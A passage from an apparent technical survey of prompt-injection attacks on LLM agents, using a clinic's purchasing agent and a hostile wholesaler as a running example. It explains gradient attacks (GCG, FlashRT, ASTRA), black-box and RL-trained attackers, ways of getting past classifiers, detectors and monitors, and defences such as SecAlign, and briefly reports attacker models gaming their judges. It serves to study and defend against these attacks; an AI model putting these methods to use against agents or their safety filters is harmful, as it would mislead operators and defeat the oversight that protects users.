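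The clinic must choose how much its agent should adapt, and to what. The agent could adjust freely on delivery dates or order sizes, where both sides may gain, while the software enforces the $9 ceiling and the rule about rival quotes. The clinic could also compare each supplier's deals with the best outside offer at the time. That would show whether the deals were drifting against the clinic, even if every message in the history were honest.

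## White-box attacks that use the victim's gradients

If the clinic's agent runs on an open-weight model, the wholesaler can download a copy, test messages on it in private and compute gradients through it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard way to turn those gradients into attack text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a jailbreak. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to injection by changing only the input and the target output.

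### One step of GCG

The attacker first writes an instruction by hand, such as an order to confirm the purchase at $14 a box. This is the payload. After it comes a suffix of perhaps 20 tokens, which often starts as a row of exclamation marks, and the search changes only this suffix. It tries to minimise the loss

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) = -\log P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

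which falls towards zero as the target output $y^{*}$ becomes certain. The attacker supplies the words of the target, so the model can score all of them in one forward pass (one run from input to output) without writing anything.

Gradients describe smooth changes, but nothing lies halfway between the tokens "box" and "price". GCG therefore represents each position in the suffix as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient treats these entries as if they could vary smoothly, which gives a slope for every possible replacement. Each step then runs as follows:

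1. A backward pass through the model computes the slopes at every position.
2. For each position, the program lists the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. It picks 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists and runs the model on each to find its exact loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again, usually for 500 steps.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions gives two million possible swaps. The program uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of them.

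A toy example shows why the test is necessary. Suppose the suffix has one position, the vocabulary has five tokens, and the model represents each token as a single number $e$. Let the loss be $0.5 + (e-2)^2/2$. The current token, "box", has $e = 0$, so the loss is 2.5 and its slope is −2. The gradient therefore predicts a loss of $2.5 - 2e$ for any other token.

| Token | $e$ | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of the target |
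|---|---|---|---|---|
| box (current) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| now | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| deal | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| final | 5 | −7.5 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| blue | −1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.7% |

The gradient ranks "final" first, although that swap would make the target far less likely. Its predicted loss of −7.5 is impossible, since a probability can't exceed 1. The prediction extends the slope at "box" in a straight line, while the real curve turns upwards after $e = 2$. The gradient is still useful here because it rules out "blue". If the program tests the other three tokens, it finds that "deal" is best. In real models the slopes may help much less. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that random swaps did about as well on average in one injection task.

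### One text for many tasks

A suffix that works for one request may fail when the next is worded differently. A universal attack avoids this by optimizing a single suffix across many requests. To find such a suffix, Zou and colleagues started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using every request from the start.

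Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, developed the first version designed for injection. They optimised a trigger with 15 tokens before the payload and five after it. At each step, the program combined the trigger with random tasks, payloads and surrounding text. The target was the answer the model would give to the payload alone, so nobody had to write a target for each of the thousands of payloads. After the search, an attacker can reuse the trigger with new instructions.

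The triggers made four open models of the time carry out the payload in 91% of test cases on average, counting cases where the model also did its original task. That was at least twice the rate of the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Pasquini and colleagues also banned line breaks from the triggers, because software that splits documents into chunks often cuts at line breaks. With 500-character chunks, a common default, the trigger and payload got through splitting and retrieval intact in about 80% of tests.

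### Targets, tokens and filters

The attacker has to choose the target output before the search begins. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used the opening of a compliant answer. They warn against targeting only its first word, because the suffix could then produce that word by changing the subject. When the victim is an agent, the target is a particular tool call, or a thought that leads to one. In *FlashRT*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked a medical-records agent by placing text among 100 past cases from its memory. Their target was a sentence in which the agent states that it needs to delete the database. The optimised text produced this sentence in every test, compared with 68% for a handwritten attack. The researchers didn't measure whether the agent then deleted anything.

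The search works on tokens, but the attacker has to send text, which the victim's software may split into different tokens. If the search puts "glo" next to "ves", the software may turn the result into the single token "gloves", which has a different effect. Attack programs can convert each candidate to text and back, and discard any whose tokens change. The last token of the attack may also merge with whatever follows it.

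The optimised text usually looks strange. Pasquini and colleagues' triggers mixed word fragments with brackets and comment symbols from computer code. Their search excluded the exact tags that mark instructions but often produced close imitations of them. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that text can take on a role through its style. Pasquini and colleagues recommend removing both the tags and near-copies of them. A list of known triggers would be less useful, since two searches with the same settings produced triggers that shared only 5% of their tokens.

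A trained filter can catch more, but an attacker with access to the filter can include it in the search. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that detects injections. With the filter in place, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded. When they added the filter's loss to the objective, 74% to 92% of the optimised attacks got past both the filter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A filter that the attacker can't download would be harder to defeat this way.

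### The cost of long contexts

GCG needs a lot of memory and time when the context is long. The backward pass has to keep intermediate results for the whole context, so it often needs two to four times as much memory as a forward pass. The forward passes that test candidates take most of the running time. They can reuse results for the tokens before the attack text, but have to recompute the rest for each candidate.

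FlashRT saves time by recomputing only part of the text that follows the attack, by default the 20% that the target output draws on most. To save memory, it computes the gradient from a random 20% of the context, and draws a new sample if 100 candidates in a row bring no improvement. A rough gradient is acceptable because the search uses it only to find candidate swaps, but a rough loss is more dangerous because the search uses it to choose which swap to keep. When Wang and colleagues ran the whole search on 20% of the context, the attack succeeded in only 54 to 64% of cases.

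The table compares FlashRT with an improved version of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B. Both had the same success rate on each dataset.

| Dataset (average context) | Success rate | Memory, GCG | Memory, FlashRT | Time, GCG | Time, FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (11,214 words) | 94% | 91.9 GB | 41.6 GB | 4,210 s | 959 s |
| NarrativeQA (18,409 words) | 98% | 168.7 GB | 53.7 GB | 2,695 s | 1,040 s |
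| GovReport (8,734 words) | 100% | 88.3 GB | 36.3 GB | 1,132 s | 520 s |

For a context of 32,000 tokens, memory use fell from 264.1 GB with standard GCG software to 65.7 GB. The reduction is largest when the attack text is near the beginning or middle of the context, as the wholesaler's first message would be by round ten. An attack on a document as long as a short book now takes less than 20 minutes on a rented server, so cost alone is unlikely to protect the clinic.

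### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign are two defences that use training to make a model ignore instructions in untrusted text. Both put the user's instruction and the outside data between special marker tokens, and a filter removes any copies of those markers from the data. The training examples contain data with an injected instruction at the end. Let $x$ be such an input, $y_w$ the right answer to the user's instruction, and $y_l$ the answer to the injected one. StruQ trains the model only to give the right answer:

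$$L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak, because a model can give billions of different answers and making one of them likelier says little about the others. SecAlign therefore also makes the wrong answer less likely, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

$$L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

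Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 30 and doesn't change that of the right one, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(3)$, about 0.05. The same change would not affect StruQ's loss, which doesn't contain $y_l$.

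Chen and colleagues tested both defences with an injected instruction to print the word "Hacked". The table gives the highest success rate among three optimisation-based attacks, including GCG.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign in this test, and the models' ordinary answers didn't get worse. Training used only handwritten injections, because running GCG inside the training loop would have taken thousands of GPU hours. Chen and colleagues note that they didn't test injections spread over several turns, and they recommend combining SecAlign with other defences.

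### Attacking the model's attention

An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients of quantities other than the target's probability. For example, the attacker could add the score from Ye and colleagues' probe to the loss and search for text that the model represents as the user's own words.

Pandya and colleagues used attention instead. Each attention layer contains several heads, which weight the earlier tokens separately. If all the weight fell on the payload, the model would in effect see no other instruction. Their attack, ASTRA, searches for tokens that move the weights in this direction. For head $h$, the loss is

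$$L_h = 1 - \sum_{j \in \text{payload}} A_h(j),$$

where $A_h(j)$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model is about to write its next token. If the payload receives 0.2 of the weight, the loss is 0.8. A model has about a thousand heads, most of which barely affect the target word. Pandya and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each head matters, dropped the bottom 75%, and weighted the rest accordingly. After 350 steps with this loss, they switched to ordinary GCG for another 150.

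They tested the attack on 40 of the 208 tasks that Chen and colleagues used, with the same payload and with defended models from the original researchers. The table shows the success rates against SecAlign.

| Optimised tokens (before + after the payload) | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
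| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ did worse. With 20 tokens, GCG alone broke 28 of the 40 tasks on Mistral and 23 on Llama. ASTRA then broke 10 more on Mistral and 8 more on Llama, bringing the totals to 95% and 78%.

Pandya and colleagues attribute the gains down the table to the larger number of tokens. But the five tokens added in the second row were also the first placed before the payload, so their position may explain part of the jump on Llama. A real attacker has no strict limit on the number of tokens or their position. ASTRA was about twice as slow as GCG and needed much more memory, and ten of the 50 tasks that the researchers first selected were too large for their hardware. ASTRA also assumed that the attacker knew the entire context, which the wholesaler wouldn't.

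### Was the defence strong or the search weak?

Chen and colleagues report that their strongest optimised attack succeeded 1% of the time against SecAlign on Mistral-7B, while Pandya and colleagues reached 32.5% with plain GCG and the same number of tokens. One difference is that Pandya and colleagues started from random tokens instead of a fixed string. If the starting point matters this much, a low success rate may mean only that the search got stuck.

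Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, provide strong evidence that effective suffixes can exist against a defended model even when plain GCG seldom finds them. Defensive training produces a series of intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Yang and colleagues attacked the undefended model first, then used the successful suffix as the starting point for attacking the next checkpoint, and continued until they reached the fully defended model. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, this succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 12% for plain GCG with the same number of steps. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 96% and 22%.

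Outsiders don't normally have the training checkpoints, but they may not need them if a defended version of a public model is also released. They can imitate the stages of training by mixing the original and defended weights in varying proportions. Yang and colleagues made 51 such mixtures, and their attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases.

They also optimised a universal suffix on ten tasks against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, and it worked on 75.3% of 198 new tasks. Every version they tried worked on all ten training tasks, but longer suffixes did worse on new ones, with success falling to 45.5% at 30 tokens. More tokens helped Pandya and colleagues because they wrote a separate attack for each task, but an attacker who doesn't know the task can't improve a suffix just by making it longer.

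Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to either attack, though Pandya and colleagues thank the defences' developers for feedback. Chen's group has since built a stronger version of SecAlign, which Meta released in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues started with the universal suffix they had developed against the older defence, ran five more steps of GCG on the new 8-billion-parameter model, and succeeded on 78.3% of new tasks. With FlashRT, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 96 to 100% of cases on the same model and in 72 to 96% on the larger one, where handwritten attacks succeeded in at most 6%.

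Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted answer appeared anywhere in the output, so some of the successes may only have mentioned it. Even so, this type of training doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights, though it is still worth using against handwritten injections. Developers can also run Yang and colleagues' attack before a release and add the suffixes it finds to the training data.

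### From one output to a lasting belief or policy

All these attacks aim at a single output that the attacker can write down in advance. To plant a belief, the attacker could minimise the same sum of losses as in a universal attack, with questions in place of tasks. Existing software could do this. The targets could come from the model itself, as in Neural Exec. The wholesaler would state in the system prompt of its own copy of the model that a fire has halved the supply of gloves, ask it the questions, and record its answers. It would then have to test the suffix on new questions, since the suffix might work only on the original ones, just as Yang and colleagues' longer suffixes worked only on their training tasks. For a lasting effect, some of the questions should come after several more rounds of negotiation, whose content the wholesaler can only guess.

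A policy is harder to optimise for because it has no single target output. One shortcut is to write a script of the ideal negotiation and maximise the probability of the buyer's lines. This takes little compute, because the model again only scores given text and doesn't generate any. But if each reply has a 90% chance of following the script, only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of ten-round negotiations follow it to the end. After the first deviation, the buyer is responding to a history that the search did not include.

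The alternative is to let the model write its own replies and reward the text for the resulting profit. A reply is a random sample of tokens, so the gradient can't pass through it from one round to the next. Reinforcement learning has a standard way around this. The attacker runs $N$ negotiations, records its total profit $U_n$ in each, and estimates the gradient of its expected profit $J$ as

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (U_n - \bar{U}) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log P_\theta\big(b_t^{(n)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

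where $\bar{U}$ is the average profit and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for policies. If one negotiation earned 5 and another earned 1, the average is 3. The gradient then favours tokens that make the buyer's replies in the first negotiation more likely and those in the second less likely. The computer can process the rounds one at a time, so memory doesn't have to grow with the number of gradients. The estimate is very noisy, however, because swapping one token usually changes the profit much less than chance does.

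Testing the candidates would take even more computation. GCG tests 512 swaps per step, with one forward pass each. If each test needed 20 negotiations of ten rounds, the model would have to write 102,400 replies for a single step and about 51 million for 500 steps. FlashRT would also need changes, since it selects the tokens to recompute by their influence on a fixed target.

The attacker could instead replace each sampled reply with a weighted mixture of tokens, so the gradient could pass through every round, but the real victim would never read such mixtures. Zou and colleagues tested an earlier method that used mixtures for the attack text itself, and it never produced the exact target strings.

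If the clinic's agent keeps notes between deals, the wholesaler may be able to avoid most of these difficulties. Its target could be a sentence for the agent to write in those notes, such as "Supplies are short, so it is wise to order early." GCG already handles single outputs of this kind. The software would load the note into later negotiations without the strange suffix, so the search would not have to cover those rounds.

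## Black-box attacks that use only the victim's answers

If the clinic's agent runs on a commercial model that only its provider can inspect, the wholesaler can't compute gradients through it. Black-box attacks automate trial and error instead. A program writes candidate messages, sends them to the victim, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates.

### Why a graded score helps

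The simplest score is yes or no, depending on whether the agent confirmed the order at $14 a box. If 1% of the candidate messages would succeed, the attacker needs 1/0.01 = 100 queries on average to find one, and can't tell which of the failed messages came closest. The chance of 100 failures in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 queries.

Suppose a message works only if it has two features, such as looking like a routine order form and giving a reason for the higher price. If each feature independently appears in 10% of candidates, both appear together in 1%. If the score gives one point per feature, the attacker can keep the part of a message that earned the first point and vary only the rest. A candidate has at least one feature 19% of the time, so the first point takes about 5 queries on average. The second takes about 10 more, for a total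 of about 15, compared with 100 to find both features at once.

In a price negotiation, the attacker can use the victim's counter-offer directly as a graded score. A message that moves the clinic's bid from $8 to $8.50 has had some effect, even if the agent still refuses $14. The attacker can also use the wholesaler's total profit as the score, which lets a black-box search aim at a lasting change of policy without the noisy gradient estimate that a white-box attack would need. However, each query then requires a whole negotiation. For most other goals, the attacker needs a second model to score how close each attempt came.

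### Search by an attacker model

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a jailbreak, uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a first prompt. PAIR sends it to the victim, and a judge model rates the answer from 1 to 10. The attacker model reads the prompt, the answer and the rating before it writes the next version. PAIR runs several of these conversations in parallel, but each follows a single line of revisions, so one that starts with a bad idea may never produce a prompt that works.

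Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues published later that year, explores several revisions at each step and drops the weak ones. Its inputs are a goal, an attacker model, an evaluator model and limits on the size of the tree. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several revisions of every attempt that the program has kept.
2. The evaluator discards revisions that no longer pursue the goal, before they cost a query.
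3. The program sends the rest to the victim, and the evaluator scores the answers.
4. The program keeps the attempts with the highest scores and starts the next round with them.

For example, two attempts with two revisions each give four candidates. If the evaluator drops one as off-topic and scores the others 2, 6 and 7, the program continues from the two that scored 6 and 7. The original settings allow four revisions per attempt, ten remaining candidates per round and ten rounds, so a run takes at most 400 queries. The program returns the first attempt that succeeds, or nothing if none does.

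The search depends on differences between the scores. If the clinic's agent ignores the injection however it is worded, its answers are all the same and the evaluator can't rank the attempts. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces a learned attacker, reports that PAIR and TAP often do less well when adapted to injection. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) suggest this is because an injection needs a particular tool call with exactly the right values, whereas a jailbreak mainly has to make the model compliant.

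### Evolution and sampling

The simplest alternative is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker writes N independent attempts and hopes that one works. An evolutionary search keeps a pool of texts. In each round it alters some of them, scores the new versions and replaces the worst texts in the pool with the best new ones, and at the end it returns the best text. A language model can make the alterations, which keeps the text readable. If most later versions descend from one early success, the pool fills with near-copies and the search stops improving.

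Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested two searches of this kind on Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model. The first changed 30% of a single text at random, kept the change if the score rose, and succeeded in 30% of cases. The second, an evolutionary search in which a language model made the changes, succeeded in 40%, close to the 42.5% for their own learned attacker, AutoInject. Against OpenAI's more robust GPT-5-nano, the evolutionary search succeeded in 13.9% of cases on a set of banking tasks, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. The researchers wrote their own version of the evolutionary search because its inventors hadn't released the code, so the original might do better.

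Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, also compared an attacker model that could see the results of its earlier attempts with the same model sampling attacks without seeing them. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

### Training the attacker

A search starts again for every new goal. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights, so attacks that worked become more likely in later attempts. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and called the method RL-Hammer.

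The input is a list of things the attacker might want, such as a payment or a password. For each goal, the attacker model writes eight injections. The program puts each one in a tool result and checks whether the victim calls the right tool with the right values. A success earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a failure earns 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each injection with the others in its group:

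$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of the eight injections succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful injection gets $A = 2.6$ and each failure gets −0.4, so the update makes the successful injection more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, all eight fail in $0.99^8$, or 92%, of groups.

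Training directly against well-defended models therefore stalled near zero. Wen and colleagues solved this by training against an easy victim and a robust one at the same time. An injection gets a reward of 1 if it works on both, $\alpha$ if it works only on the robust model, and $1-\alpha$ if it works only on the easy one, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The attacker first learns injections that work on the easy victim, and some of them also work on the robust one. An attacker trained only on Llama never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded in 98% of tests.

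The table shows results on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results, with 100 test goals per model.

| Victim | Better of two handwritten attacks | RL-Hammer trained on that victim |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |

InjecAgent makes the attack easier because the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the user asked for the attacker's task directly, the agents completed it in only 63% and 40% of cases, so the attack's success rates were fairly close to the maximum possible.

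The attacker model wrote eight injections for each of the 310 training goals in each of 40 passes, for a total of 99,200. Wen and colleagues describe the number of queries as the main drawback and warn that a provider might notice them and ban the attacker. After training, the attack is easy to reuse because the attacker model often settles on one opening and one closing passage that work when placed around almost any goal. The attacker can copy those passages and discard the model.

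These texts read like ordinary, if insistent, English. A filter that looks for improbable text caught none of them, while Wen and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini detector caught 85%. When they added a reward for getting past that detector, the new injections evaded all four detectors tested and still succeeded 97% of the time. A defender who uses such a detector should therefore not tell senders which messages it blocked. In a case study in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an agent trained on its own past failures still resisted RL-Hammer after 20 passes of training, but that is a single example.

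### Learning when success is rare

AutoInject, the method of Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, needs fewer queries for a single goal. The program remembers the best injection so far, and a feedback model estimates the probability that each new one is better. This estimate becomes part of the reward:

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{success}} + \beta\, r_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{better}}.$$

The second term rewards injections that let the agent finish the user's own task, which makes the attack harder to notice. The attacker can leave this term out if the result of that task isn't visible. The three weights set how much each term counts. Suppose two injections both fail, but the feedback model gives one a 70% chance of beating the current best and the other 20%. Their rewards now differ, so the update can learn from them even though both failed.

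Chen, Zhang and Tramèr measured the benefit by removing parts of the method, again on the banking tasks.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the feedback model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The feedback model made almost no difference on the easier victim, because ordinary successes were common enough to learn from. It added 11.6 percentage points on the harder one, as expected when successes are rare.

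AutoInject was limited to 260 queries for each combination of user task and attacker goal. A wholesaler could send that many, and could tell whether an attempt had worked by whether an order arrived. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases on the full benchmark, compared with 24% for the best handwritten template, although the templates couldn't adapt to each case. The attack had trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model consistently asked for clarification before acting. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr suggest training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. The clinic, for example, could have a person approve any order above the usual price.

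### An attacker trained at industrial scale

OpenAI has taken this approach furthest with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. Wallace and colleagues placed GPT-Red in tasks where it could edit one piece of untrusted content, such as an email or a search result, and test drafts on the victim before submitting a final version. The attacker earned a reward for a valid, successful attack, while the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

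OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red often saw the probabilities of the victim's output tokens, so some of its training was grey-box.

In one test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the software allowed. A hard limit like the clinic's $9 ceiling protects against such an attack only if it is close to a sensible price.

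OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and uses its attacks to train new models. In the same competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. A wholesaler would have to build its own attacker, and its victims would already have trained against a very strong one.

### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker can avoid querying the victim by optimising the injection on a surrogate model and sending only the finished text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, guide this optimisation with the surrogate's internal activations. They collected injections from an online game, split them into beginnings, middles and ends, and recombined the parts into 4,000 templates. They ran these on five tasks, recorded the surrogate's activations and whether each attack worked, and trained a small classifier on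 the results. The classifier gives each attack an "energy" score $E$, which should be lower for attacks that are more likely to work.

The search starts from one template. At each step it picks a random token, and BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, suggests a replacement. The program accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}\,\frac{q_{\text{old}}}{q_{\text{new}}}\right),$$

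where $q$ is the probability that BERT gives each word in that position. If both words are equally likely, a change that lowers the energy from 2 to 1 always passes. One that raises it from 2 to 3 passes 37% of the time, which helps the search leave a dead end. The output is the text with the lowest energy.

The attacks succeeded in 49.6% of tests across five models, and in 36.6% of those on tasks outside the training set. Two of the five victims were also surrogates, so the average probably overstates transfer to an unfamiliar model. The energy formula is also questionable because it adds the classifier's outputs for success and failure. A low energy could therefore mean that the classifier is confident the attack will fail.

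Because the attacker searches on a surrogate model, the victim's owner sees no failed attempts. But the attacker also gets no feedback from the victim to correct the search where the two models differ, a problem that also affects strings optimised with GCG.

### Losses from a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model and show them the training loss. That loss is closely related to the negative log-probability of the desired output, which GCG minimises. In 2025, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues used it in a grey-box attack called Fun-tuning. The attacker submits candidate injections as training examples, each with the target output as its "correct" answer, and sets the learning rate so low that the model barely changes. The reported losses show which candidates bring the model closest to the target. A greedy search keeps the best ones and varies them again.

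The loss tells an attacker more than the model's answers do. If a change raises the target's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the loss falls from 13.8 to 9.2, but an attacker who sees only answers would almost certainly record two failures. Fun-tuning succeeded in 65 to 82% of tests on Google's Gemini models of the time. Providers could round the losses, hide them or forbid tiny learning rates, but honest developers need the losses to see whether their training works. The attack works only on models that their providers offer for fine-tuning.

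### Attacks that revise themselves during a long task

Most of these attacks target one or two tool calls. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to control an agent through longer sequences. The attacker is the agent's own user, who wants it to do something its system prompt forbids. This user can't see the system prompt or the weights, but can query the agent repeatedly and edit the descriptions and outputs of its tools. An attacker might get that control by publishing a tool that the agent's operator later installs. The attack is therefore black-box with respect to the model, but it requires much more access to the surrounding system than an ordinary user has.

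ECLIPSE first plans in a sandbox, where a copy of the agent works with simulated tools. ECLIPSE proposes a chain of tool calls, runs it, checks that each step supplies what the next one needs, and revises any step that fails. It then rewrites the plan as an ordinary-looking request and edits the tool descriptions so that each step seems to lead to the next. During the real task, it compares the agent's calls with the plan and adds a hint to the next tool result if the agent repeats itself or departs from the plan.

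The benchmark had 120 harmful tasks, and nearly all needed at least five tool calls. The table gives success rates with and without a language model monitoring for attacks.

| Victim | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 93.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 60.0% |

The hints during the task added little. On DeepSeek with the monitor, the disguised request alone succeeded in 27.5% of cases. Editing the tool descriptions raised this to 66.7%, and adding the hints raised it to 69.2%, or three more tasks out of 120. Control over the tools therefore helped the attacker more than the ability to react during the task, and an operator could remove much of the danger by reviewing every change to a tool's description.

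Among other defences, a detector that checked inputs left the success rate at 85.8%, while one that examined the whole sequence of actions lowered it to 43.3%. SecAlign lowered it to 0.8%, but Zhao and colleagues caution that the model may simply have become worse at long tasks. The wholesaler could gain part of this access by offering the clinic an ordering tool. But the wholesaler still couldn't write the user's request, and every version in the comparison included such a request.

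### Budgets, repeated probing and refusals

Failed attempts can warn the victim. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret file from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the file. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When it read several emails in one batch, obvious early attacks made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval switched to a fresh context for each email. Google also suspended the assistant's account for three days because of the unusual traffic.

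This is encouraging for defenders, but the assistant had instructions not to reply, so the attackers had almost no feedback to learn from. The clinic's agent has to answer suppliers, but it could still record each supplier's failed attempts, limit the number of conversations and give no detailed reasons when it refuses. A careful wholesaler would practise elsewhere, as GPT-Red did, by renting the same commercial model and building an imitation of the clinic's agent. Only the model's provider could then notice the probing.

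The attacker model may also refuse to write attacks. In their early experiments, Wallace and colleagues avoided this by using an internal model trained only to be helpful, which outsiders don't have. PAIR and TAP used Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training. A model is less likely to refuse to write the wholesaler's false story about a factory fire, because a request for a persuasive sales message looks harmless.

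### Misjudged scores

An attacker model learns whatever earns the reward, including ways to fool the judge. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that an attack may count as successful because it exploits a weakness in the judge instead of the victim. In a simpler case, Wen and colleagues gave a small separate reward for correct formatting, and the attacker model mastered the formatting instead of the attack.

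A program that checks whether the agent sent the money is much harder to fool than a model that rates an answer from 1 to 10. Wallace and colleagues also gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules, such as editing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. A program can't check an agent's beliefs so simply. A model acting as judge might give a 10 to a buyer that repeats the story about the fire but doesn't raise its offer, and the search would collect messages that produce only the repetition.

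### One trick in thousands of versions

Once an attacker model finds an attack that works, training does little to push it toward others. RL-Hammer usually ended each training run with a single attack pattern. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding variety, but the model earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant questions before the same injection. Separate runs settled on different patterns, so training several attackers is one way to get more variety. Wallace and colleagues saw the same loss of variety when GPT-Red's predecessors trained against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem.

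This matters for defence because developers retrain their agents on the attacks they find. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study of this problem by researchers from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on the same Qwen3-4B agent, retrained one copy of the agent on the attacks from each, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

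| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Success of the worst unfamiliar attack after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence, and the same happened in three of the four set-ups. PISmith includes a term meant to keep its output varied, but the researchers found that both tools mostly reworded a few tricks and, from early in training, produced few new ones.

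The final test had only 40 tasks, so the difference is 19 tasks against 11. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The collections also came from different tools and may differ in more than size and variety. Training on random samples of different sizes from one collection would separate these effects. The result shows only that the larger collection helped less, not that retraining made the agent worse than before.

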